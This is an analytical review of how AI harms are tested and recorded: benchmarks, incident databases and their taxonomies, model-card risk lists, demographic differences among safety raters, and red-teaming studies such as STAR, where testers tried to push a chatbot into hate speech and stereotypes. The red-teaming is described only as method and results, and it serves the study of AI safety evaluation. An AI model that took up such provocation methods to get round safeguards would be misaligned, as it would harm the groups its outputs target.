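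Newer benchmarks test AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates their coverage of unsafe actions and misused tools as high, and their coverage of people deliberately using an agent for harm as moderate. An agent's actions leave a record that a program can check, which may help explain the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some other problems, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release, when people use the system for real tasks.

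Difficulty of measurement can't explain every gap, however. Developers reported energy use and emissions in earlier years and then largely stopped, although they could still measure both. Tests of whether a model links gender with jobs cost little to run and have existed since 2018, yet two thirds of release reports contain nothing on bias. Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on data labellers partly to a lack of reliable methods, but a company can calculate what it pays them.

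Companies also test for some harms that are very hard to measure. Nobody can safely check whether a chatbot's instructions would produce a working biological weapon, so testers rely on indirect evidence, such as whether experts find the answers useful. The frameworks require such tests anyway, and companies accept a slow and imperfect measure when they consider a harm serious enough.

Whether people consider a harm measurable also depends on which methods they know. Rauh and colleagues point out that AI practitioners are familiar with automated benchmarks and favour them. Social scientists have long used interviews, field observation and studies that follow people over several years, all of which could reveal harms that a benchmark misses. A computer scientist who calls emotional dependence unmeasurable may mean that no program can score it quickly. Professional culture is a plausible cause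 here, and the high value placed on quantitative evidence in the papers Birhane and colleagues analysed supports that explanation. But following users for a year costs far more than running a benchmark, and the model may be obsolete before the results arrive, so a sociologist with the same budget and release date might well choose the benchmark too.

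## How developers' listed risks compare with recorded incidents

Papers and release reports show which harms developers evaluate, but not whether those are the harms that occur. Incident databases offer a partial check. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares one of them with the risks that developers list for their own models. Discrimination was the most common kind of risk on the developers' lists, and it made up a much larger share of the lists than of the incidents. If professional culture made engineers overlook social harms, discrimination should have been scarce on the lists. How to interpret the comparison depends partly on how cases get into the database and who chose the categories.

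### How cases get into the databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which accepts cases from anyone. Each case needs at least one published report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it covers near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as well as harm. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for the about 3,300 reports behind them, so a fairly small group has had a lot of influence over what the database contains.

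The AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) repository is broader in scope. It includes ordinary algorithms and draws on research and court documents as well as news. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the repository's definition also covers events that only might cause harm. The repository had more than 1,500 entries in mid-2024.

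The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its record of AI incidents mostly with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) or neither. Another model then records the type of harm, its severity and the people affected, using three articles from highly ranked outlets. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so an investigation published months later is likely to be recorded as a separate case.

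All three therefore depend mainly on what journalists and other outsiders publish. Companies have little reason to volunteer their own failures.

### Who designed the categories

The AI Incident Database hosts three taxonomies, and each one's contributors are responsible for it. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, designed its taxonomy for people who work on public policy. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly.

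The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) refined it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, with help from PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety. They marked about half of the labels in their first 41 incidents as "potential" rather than "known", because news stories rarely explain what went wrong inside a model.

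This second taxonomy is the closest to what the critics of engineering have in mind. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it fits badly when an AI system does harm without a technical failure, as when someone uses a working video generator to fake a politician's speech. It also has trouble with harms to society as a whole. But Pittaras and McGregor set out to explain technical failures, and a sociologist with the same aim would probably have left out the same cases.

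The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from academic and industry frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it at several institutions, including MIT's computer science laboratory and the University of Queensland's school of psychology. They adapted a list that Google DeepMind researchers had written for language models and added a category for failures of the AI system itself. One of the taxonomy's seven domains covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, so a taxonomy with partly technical origins can include such harms.

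People can also apply the same taxonomy differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under EU law. The sample is small, but the reviewers disagreed despite coming from the same field and reading the same reports with the same instructions.

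### The Dutch benefits scandal under two taxonomies

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Most of the families had low incomes, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

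The CSET classification of *Incident 101* in the AI Incident Database records financial and intangible harm in public administration, and lists nation of origin, citizenship and immigrant status as the basis on which people were harmed. The MIT classification, which a language model produced and nobody has corrected, puts the same case under unfair discrimination, with loss of human agency and lack of robustness as secondary categories. The MIT taxonomy has no category for financial loss because it sorts risks rather than the damage people suffer.

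Both classifications are reasonable, but they could lead a team to run different tests. A team that saw the scandal as discrimination might check whether a model treats nationalities differently. One that saw it as financial harm might examine how the model's errors affect families, which would matter even if the errors fell equally on everyone.

Counting incidents is also crude, because each incident counts once however many people it harms. The AI Incident Database treats the case as a single incident dated September 2018, although one of the attached news reports has the false accusations starting in 2013 and puts the number of innocent families at 26,000. The database also counts as one incident a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll.

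### A taxonomy built with outsiders

The AIAAIC repository used a different method to choose categories. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers answered an open call to produce a taxonomy the public could use. They included journalists, lawyers and sociologists as well as computer scientists and user experience specialists. They met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus.

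The volunteers surveyed about 50 of the repository's users and asked outside experts for comments. They then independently sorted real cases from the repository, looked at where their answers differed and rewrote the definitions. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, they produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents.

Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. Psychological harm, for instance, includes addiction, isolation, over-reliance and radicalisation, all of which can develop while a system works as intended. The researchers compared their nine types with eight earlier frameworks and found that loss of autonomy, damage to reputation and damage to the environment each appeared in only three.

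This roughly fits the idea that outsiders notice harms that engineers miss, but the group also included engineers, and its paper doesn't record who proposed which category. The volunteers also started from 1,500 real cases, whereas many taxonomies start from a particular technology or a law. Engineers who had spent months reading the same cases might have written much the same list. When the paper appeared, nobody outside the group had tried to use the taxonomy, so it was unclear whether other people would find more harms with it.

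### What developers write down

Rao and colleagues collected the risks that developers listed on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 it had 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 contained a section on risks. About 96% of these sections were exact copies of another card's, including 52,983 that still had the template's request to describe the risks. Only 2,672 cards, fewer than 1% of the total, had original text in that section. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the separate risks from that text, then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,863 risks.

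They compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from the MIT repository, which represented researchers' views, and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the MIT taxonomy's seven domains. People had already labeled the researchers' risks.

Discrimination and toxicity made up over 44% of developers' risks and 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of developers' risks and 24% of incidents. Every other category was rarer on the developers' lists than among the incidents:

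| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone accounted for 15% of incidents. The evidence is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, since malicious use made up 17% of the risks researchers listed and 22% of incidents. It is also hard to infer researchers' priorities from these shares, because risk frameworks are usually meant to cover everything. Researchers who split environmental damage into four risks and mention discrimination once aren't necessarily more worried about the environment.

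The 44% figure is a problem for the critics' claim, because developers who thought social questions had no place in engineering would be unlikely to warn about discrimination more often than anything else. The result doesn't depend on counting offensive language together with unfair treatment, since unfair discrimination and misrepresentation alone made up 24% of the developers' risks. The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT taxonomy lists 115 of 988 incidents, or about 12%, in the same subcategory, though a different automated process sorted them.

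Bias and limitations may be the two largest categories partly because of the form that developers fill in. The team's instructions to GPT-4o describe the text as coming from the "Risks, Bias and Limitations section" of a model card, and anyone completing a section with that title will probably write something about both.

Developers' lists also changed quickly. In a 2022 snapshot of the same website, technical failures came first and discrimination second. By 2024 the order had reversed, and the share of risks about discrimination had more than doubled. A profession's values are unlikely to change that much in two years. Developers may have been describing different kinds of models, or adapting the risk sections of the models they had built on. Public discussion of bias may also have had an effect.

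### Faults in the model and harm in use

The critics could still be right on a narrower point, that developers favour harms they can describe as properties of a model over harms that arise from what people do with it. For example, a benchmark can check whether a model links nurses with women, because that link is a property of the model. Fraud requires a fraudster and a victim, who are not part of the model.

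Several entries that Rao and colleagues quote fit this idea. Developers mention "context window saturation", meaning that a model has run out of room for text, and trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). One card for a video generator lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". This describes what the model does, and the reader has to work out that someone might use the faces for a scam.

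The worries of the AI experts in Pew's survey and the safety evaluations that Rauh and colleagues counted fit the same distinction. Engineers' professional culture may therefore leave room for social harms, provided they can be described as defects. In the Dutch case, a developer with this outlook might have warned that the model was biased by nationality without considering what the tax authority would do to the families the model flagged.

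A model card describes a model, so we would expect it to concentrate on the model's properties. Someone who uploads a general-purpose language model often doesn't know who will download it. A lawyer or a nurse filling in the same card might list much the same risks.

Developers do consider how people use their models to some extent. Many cards warn against relying on a model for important decisions, for example by saying that it "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". These warnings seem to belong under overreliance, which in the MIT taxonomy includes the inappropriate use of AI in critical situations, but that category contains only 0.6% of the developers' risks. GPT-4o may have classified many of the warnings under unreliability instead, although Rao and colleagues found fewer than 1% of risks in the wrong category when they reviewed the whole catalogue by hand.

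Developers also seem to adjust the risks they list to suit what they are building. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, accounted for only about 2% of models on Hugging Face but 14% of the listed risks about malicious use.

The contrast between developers and researchers also counts against education as the main cause. Rao and colleagues note that many developers are also researchers, so the two groups presumably overlap in what they studied. Yet socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' list and less than 2% of the developers'. If a computer scientist writes about inequality in a research paper and about text length in a model card, the document's purpose explains the difference better than the degree does. Rao and colleagues didn't examine what either group had studied, so this is an inference.

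An experiment could help show whether engineers' professional culture or the usual form does more to shape the risks they list. Researchers could ask engineers and people from other fields to write the risk section for the same model. Half of each group would use the usual form, and half would use one with questions about who might use the model and whom it might harm. If engineers using the second form named fraud and dependence as often as the others using it, the usual form would be the main problem.

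### How good a yardstick incidents are

Recorded incidents are only a rough guide to which harms matter, and some of the mismatch between them and developers' lists arises because the two sources cover different systems. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face. The incident database includes self-driving cars, warehouse robots and a great many deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures of people). Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of its incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A text classifier can't produce deepfakes, so its developer hasn't overlooked anything by leaving deepfake scams off the list.

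The mix of incidents also changes from year to year. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same database, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Rao and colleagues' figure, from January 2025, was 22%. Unchanged model cards from before July 2024 now look further out of step with events than they did then.

Some of these changes may reflect shifts in news coverage rather than in the harms themselves. TIME reports that cases of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while those involving people's relationships with chatbots, including apparent psychosis, rose. Discrimination may have declined, or journalists may have moved on to a newer subject. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that the share of coverage rose steadily for some themes, fell for others and fluctuated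 for the rest. Geography also affects which incidents are recorded. According to an early AI Incident Database post about its data, most of the database's submitters were in the English-speaking world.

Slow and widely spread harms are the hardest to record. Paeth and colleagues ask how a database should handle a harm that affects thousands of people but can't be observed in any one of them. Their example is a YouTube algorithm that allegedly showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the election result. They chose to include such cases, but few reach the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

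The researchers' 18% for such harms is therefore poor evidence that they exaggerate. Rao and colleagues go further and call the researchers' focus forward-looking, because these harms take longer to appear and attract less news coverage. That may be true, but if so, the database can't be evidence for or against the researchers' focus.

For discrimination, the gap between developers' warnings and recorded incidents could have two other explanations. Developers may test for bias and correct it before release, so fewer cases reach the news. A large gap would then be a sign of success. Cases may also go unrecorded because people often don't notice that an algorithm has treated them unfairly. The true share of discrimination could then be well above 27%, and the developers' lists might be closer to reality than the recorded incidents are. Comparing models whose developers had tested for bias with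 similar models whose developers hadn't would help separate these explanations, provided outsiders audited both groups instead of waiting for complaints.

The size of the gap also depends on the taxonomy. When Rao and colleagues sorted the developers' risks by the DeepMind list, over 62% fell under representation and toxicity, compared with 44% under discrimination and toxicity in the MIT version. The DeepMind list has no category for a model that works badly, so GPT-4o grouped many such faults with stereotypes. GPT-4o's own errors are probably a smaller problem. Its labels matched human labels on 84% of 50 sampled risks, and its errors would have had to be mostly in the same direction to create a gap of 17 points.

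Copied text is a bigger problem for the comparison. Rao and colleagues say they used all 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. If so, a few popular model cards could dominate the result, because other developers copy their text along with the model. But the shares the paper reports for discrimination and technical failures match those for the 2,863 distinct risks. Either the duplicates have almost exactly the same mix of risks as the originals, or the comparison used only the distinct risks.

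A developer can copy a warning about bias without ever checking the model for it. Most of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues read had nothing on bias, so warnings may be much more common than test results. Conversations that users have flagged might be a better standard for judging tests, and the team behind STAR compared its testers' dialogues with some of them. Rao and colleagues' catalogue links each risk to a particular model, so someone could check how many of the models with a warning about bias also have a measurement of it.

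## Whether raters from different backgrounds judge the same output differently

A test records an output as a failure only if somebody judges it harmful. If two raters disagree about the same picture or chatbot answer, the test result may depend on which of them the company hired. The fourth step of the critics' claim, that other people would have found different failures, is therefore partly about how people judge outputs.

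Several large studies have compared how people from different backgrounds judge the same output, but they group raters by age, gender and ethnicity, not by profession. No published study appears to have had engineers and other people rate the same AI outputs. The existing studies therefore offer only an analogy for engineers. If demographic background changes what people call harmful, professional background might too.

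### Many raters for each output

Most rating projects collect three to five opinions on each item, too few to show whether raters from different groups judge it differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited raters across ethnic groups, age groups and genders, and dropped 19 for careless work, leaving 104 ratings of every conversation.

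Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this design to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model made from it. They recruited 637 raters in the US and Britain and divided them by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities into 30 groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Some of the ethnic categories were broad, with "South Asian" including Southeast Asians and "East Asian" including people from the Middle East.

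Each person rated about 50 pairs, giving one score for how harmful they found the image and another for how harmful other people would find it. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, were:

| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
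| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the probability that a member of one group would give a higher score than a member of another, for images on the same topic and with the raters' other traits held constant. With ties counted as half, a probability of 0.5 means no difference. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability was 0.55 for women against men and 0.57 for Black raters against White raters. Ties were common because so many people chose "not at all harmful", and they pull these figures towards 0.5. The gap between Black and White raters looks wider in the average scores. Age made almost no difference, with a probability of 0.503 for the youngest group against the oldest.

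The gaps narrowed when people rated harm to others, to 0.52 for women compared with men and 0.53 for Black compared with White raters. White raters' average for harm to others (1.15) was close to the harm Black raters reported to themselves (1.20). These are averages, so the two groups may have had different images in mind, but a company might get some of the benefit of a diverse panel just by asking its raters to think about other people.

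AI workers are about three-quarters male, so the gap between men's and women's ratings could matter for testing. On these figures, it wouldn't change the average much. A panel with three men to every woman would average about 0.91 for harm to themselves, compared with 0.97 for an evenly split panel. The gap could matter more for particular images.

### Simulated panels of five

To identify those images, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of a realistic size. They drew five ratings of an image from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then checked whether one set averaged above the threshold for "unsafe" and the other below it. They repeated this 100 times and kept the cases where the two sets split this way in at least half of the runs.

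Of 450 bias cases, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, while White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm. The choice of raters would therefore change the verdict on about one in 20 of the bias cases, which the researchers had chosen to be contentious.

Some groups may have flagged more images because they give higher scores. With a fixed threshold, a panel that scores everything half a point higher will flag more images without noticing anything new. South Asian raters fit this explanation, because they also flagged more of the violent and sexually explicit images. Latinx raters fit it less well, because they reported less harm to themselves than most other groups and stood out mainly on bias.

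In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings to show that people also differ in how they use rating scales. They checked whether each group gave higher scores to images that professional raters, trained in safety policy, had called unsafe. Among East Asian raters, images scored 3 weren't consistently more likely to have been called unsafe than images scored 1. Yet East Asian and Latinx raters separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that every group flagged the same number of images, would help show whether the groups object to different things.

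### Raters trained in safety policy

DIVE comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders when it compares policy-trained professional raters with its diverse panel. The images came from a public contest in which people wrote innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce something harmful. Five of the professional raters had already judged each entry. Rastogi and colleagues used the diverse panel's most common score as their standard. By that standard, the professional raters had missed many of the bias cases and a smaller share of the explicit and violent ones.

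Two automatic safety filters had the same weakness. The filters and the policy raters all passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. The critics would expect this, since recognising a stereotype takes more cultural knowledge than recognising blood.

But the researchers had chosen images that divided opinion. Each image had six earlier verdicts, one from the contestant who submitted it as unsafe and five from the policy raters. The researchers prioritised images with the most evenly split verdicts, then those where most policy raters had disagreed with the contestant. As a result, in 76% of the chosen pairs most policy raters had not called the image unsafe, compared with 47% in the original collection. Almost any new panel would find harms in such a set that the policy raters had missed. Even five more policy raters would probably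 flag some of the images that the first five had narrowly passed. The selection doesn't readily explain why bias did worse than the other two categories, though, because the researchers used the same rule for all three.

The two panels also had different tasks. Policy raters judged whether an image was safe under a set of guidelines, while the diverse panel rated how harmful or offensive it was. These judgments can differ because an image can be offensive without breaking a rule. For the diverse panel, the researchers used the higher of each person's two scores. No one recorded the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of policy training from that of personal background.

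In the earlier study of chatbot conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with that of in-house experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. The experts were much stricter. They judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd judged them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Majority voting may explain part of this gap, since a conversation that 45 of 104 people consider unsafe counts as safe. The experts may also have known the rules better. Either way, the result is evidence against a general rule that company insiders overlook harms that a diverse public would notice.

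Written guidelines may help raters recognise some harms that their own backgrounds would lead them to miss. Mishra and colleagues found that Black raters' scores were the worst match for the other crowd raters' judgment, but not for the policy raters' verdicts. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that crowd raters tend to underrate. If so, who writes the guidelines matters a good deal, perhaps more than who applies them.

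### What raters object to

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters left to explain their scores. A third of the raters left none, so the comments overrepresent people who had something to say. Sometimes the raters largely agreed. For one set of pictures showing only black men, they chose "stereotype" 26 times and "not harmful" four times.

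Many comments didn't fit the form's categories of bias, sexual content and violence. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, sometimes because of distorted faces. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Raters marked the result as violent 28 times, and several explained that anyone who hadn't read the prompt would take the paint for blood.

Some of the scores therefore partly measure how badly the model drew the picture. An engineer would readily see a distorted face as a fault, but might classify it as an image quality problem rather than a harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the guidelines affected which images raters flagged and how they justified their decisions. So, as with model cards, the form may explain some of the answers better than people's backgrounds do.

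### How well demographics predict a rating

A person's demographic group is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular output. Agreement among all the DIVE raters was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.25 among women and 0.26 among Black raters. Even people of the same age group and ethnicity mostly disagreed. Young Black raters, the most cohesive group that Rastogi and colleagues found, agreed with one another at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24.

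In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person had rated a text. They combined five datasets, including the 350 chatbot conversations, with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The tasks included judging how offensive, polite or safe a text was. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a unique identification number for the rater, or both.

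For raters whose other answers were in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little, and identification numbers improved them much more. Demographics added almost nothing for raters who were not in the training data. The small improvement from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had evidently used these combinations to identify individual raters and learned little about how groups such as older women rate texts.

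A larger model might have learned more, and four traits leave out much about a person. But other methods give similar results. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Race had no significant effect by itself. Men and more educated raters gave lower scores, and AI practitioners tend to be male and well educated. The researchers point out that their design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation is between requests.

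GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when the researchers showed it 100 of that person's earlier ratings than when they showed it average ratings. Its average error was about 20 points with the person's own ratings and 25 with the average ratings.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language and found that in two of them no rater trait had a reliable effect by itself. Some traits mattered for certain texts. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and there were signs that women rated slurs about prostitution more severely. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise reports that, of the datasets it compares, the safety ratings have the weakest link to raters' demographics.

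These results are compatible with the group differences in DIVE. A 57 to 43 split is easy to detect in tens of thousands of ratings but doesn't help much in predicting one person's answer. Overall figures can also hide larger differences on content about the rater's own group, which is why STAR compared raters inside and outside the group being attacked. A company that wants to catch stereotypes of South Asians has reason to ask South Asians to rate images of South Asians, even if ethnicity hardly affects its other ratings.

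Some disagreement may not reflect anyone's values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point swings in ratings collected by Li and colleagues when two requests for the same dangerous content differed only in wording. People may lack a settled opinion on an unfamiliar technical danger and react to how alarming the words sound. Random instability of this kind would lower agreement within every group, but it wouldn't make one group's scores consistently higher than another's.

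### Language models standing in for raters

If a language model could imitate the judgments of different groups, a company could estimate how each group would rate an output without recruiting anyone. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. They told it to score each image from the point of view of one of their 30 groups, then compared its scores with that group's real ones. The correlation was about 0.23, where 1 means the model ranked the images exactly as the people did and 0 means there was no relationship. Showing the model examples of ratings didn't help.

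When the prompt left out demographics, the correlation was only 0.024. But the prompt with demographics also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, while the other asked for a score between 0 and 4 without saying which end was worse. That explanation could account for some or all of the improvement, so the result doesn't establish that the model can predict how groups differ. Adding the explanation to both prompts would show whether including demographics improves the correlation.

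Larger models have done somewhat better on a related task. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people who chose each option in 20 collections of surveys and experiments. A model scored 0 if it did no better than guessing an even split and 100 if its predictions were perfect. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups.

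Today's much more capable models would probably score higher, since scores rose with model size and with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where opinion is divided. A company would most want a diverse panel for the divided questions. Using an AI system to decide which of an AI system's outputs would offend people is also circular, especially if both learned from the same text.

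### Comparisons by profession

A few studies are relevant to profession but don't show whether it affects raters' judgments. One of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed records raters' occupations, and occupation by itself had no reliable effect on how offensive people found Reddit comments. But the dataset has only 262 raters, so it probably includes few engineers.

One survey in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) recorded the academic backgrounds of its 163 respondents, of whom 49 came from computer science, 37 from other sciences or mathematics and 77 from the humanities. The questions were about principles, such as whether a program that recommends courses should take gender into account if this made its recommendations more accurate but steered women away from science. Someone could object to that in principle and still fail to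 notice that a list of recommended courses was skewed, so even a clear difference between fields would be weak evidence of how their members rate outputs.

Members of one profession can also disagree sharply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. In interviews, each gave a coherent clinical reason for their ratings, so the differences weren't just carelessness.

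Three people are too few to represent psychiatry, but the result suggests that people with the same training can disagree, even on their profession's own subject. Psychiatrists as a group could still differ from other raters on average. The Black raters in DIVE also disagreed a great deal among themselves, yet on average they gave higher scores than White raters.

A direct test would be fairly cheap, because the DIVE images and the chatbot conversations are public. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 per rater, or about $14,000 for all 637, although engineers might expect more. Researchers could recruit engineers and, say, nurses in equal numbers from each gender and ethnic group. Neither group should include anyone who has worked as a safety rater, since training in a company's policy could affect their judgments too.

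## Whether different testers find different failures

Suppose a company has five testers with similar training, and its chatbot has two faults, one of a familiar kind and one of an unfamiliar kind. Each tester has a 30% chance of finding the familiar fault and a 2% chance of finding the unfamiliar one. If the testers work independently, the chance that all five miss the familiar fault is 0.70⁵, or 17%, so the team has an 83% chance of finding it. By the same calculation, the team has only a 10% chance of finding the unfamiliar fault.

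The company then replaces two of the five testers with people whose odds of finding each fault are reversed. The new team finds the familiar fault 67% of the time and the unfamiliar one 54% of the time. If the familiar fault could kill someone, the drop from 83% to 67% would outweigh the gain on the unfamiliar one. Keeping all five testers and adding the two newcomers would avoid the drop but cost more. That team of seven would find the familiar fault 84% of the time and the unfamiliar one 56% of the time.

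These numbers are invented, and the gain depends on the newcomers having different blind spots. Newcomers with the same odds as the old testers would change nothing, whatever they had studied. Suppose the newcomers were mainly less skilled, with a 10% chance of finding the familiar fault and a 5% chance of finding the unfamiliar one. The team would find the familiar fault 72% of the time and the unfamiliar one only 15%. The calculation also assumes that testers miss things independently. If the original five always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they shared one list of prompts, they would do no better than a single tester.

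The company could also improve its results without hiring anyone. If a manager told two of the original testers to look for the unfamiliar fault, and this swapped their chances of finding the two faults, the figures would again be 67% and 54%. If the raters recognised the unfamiliar fault in only half of the outputs that contained it, the mixed team's recorded rate would fall from 54% to about 30%. So when two exercises report different failures, the cause may be the testers, the raters or the instructions. Most studies vary at least two of these at once.

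### Testers and raters in STAR

*STAR* comes closest to separating who tests from who judges. In January 2024, Google researchers had 225 testers hold 8,360 conversations with an unnamed commercial model, averaging about 16 turns each. Software-written instructions specified which safety rule each tester should make the model break. For hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, they also specified the race, gender or both of the people to target. Testers chose little beyond the topic.

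The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of these attacks and for other people to carry out the rest. They also compared raters from inside and outside the group. The results were:

| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who got the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers who got the model to break any rule | 41% | 35% |
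| Raters who saw a violation of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Raters who saw a violation of the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |

Of these four gaps, only the one between raters on hate speech was clearly larger than chance would produce. Switching from one kind of rater to the other would change a company's recorded rate of hate speech by nine percentage points. Switching testers would change the success rate on the assigned rule by about three points, if at all, and testers from the targeted group succeeded slightly less often.

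The text of *STAR* reports a much wider gap between raters for the two rules combined, with 45% for members of the targeted group and 30% for others. The 30% is almost certainly an error that remains in the latest version. The tables give 39% and 38% for the same rate, and the rates for others on each rule separately are both about 41%. The real gap is probably between four and seven points.

The testers' results don't show that background is irrelevant to testing. Testers told to bring out stereotypes of black women will look for them whatever their own race, but critics of engineering culture worry about testers who would never have thought to look. Success rates also don't measure which stereotypes a tester brought out, so two testers with equal rates could have brought out entirely different ones. The researchers expected members of a group to know the prejudices against it better and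 so to imitate real attackers more closely, but a success rate can't show whether they did.

The figures for breaking any rule, 41% and 35%, are weak evidence that members of the targeted group found more failures outside their instructions. The gap could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect differences in how testers judged the model's responses rather than how they tested it. Raters considered only the assigned rule, while testers reported whether the model had broken any others, so these figures probably depend on the testers' own opinions.

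The raters' written reasons are more revealing because they show that raters differed in what they noticed, as well as in how strict they were. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Two companies using different raters could therefore record different failures from the same conversations. This is fairly good evidence for a version of the last step in the critics' argument, but it concerns the people who judged the conversations, and *STAR* grouped them by race and gender rather than by profession. All the participants lived in the US, and they tested the model only in English.

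The researchers also found a failure that they could detect largely because of how they had designed the instructions. The model wasn't clearly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to produce them about some groups of women of colour. The same testers would have missed this if they had been asked to target race and gender separately.

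### Whether similar people make the same mistakes

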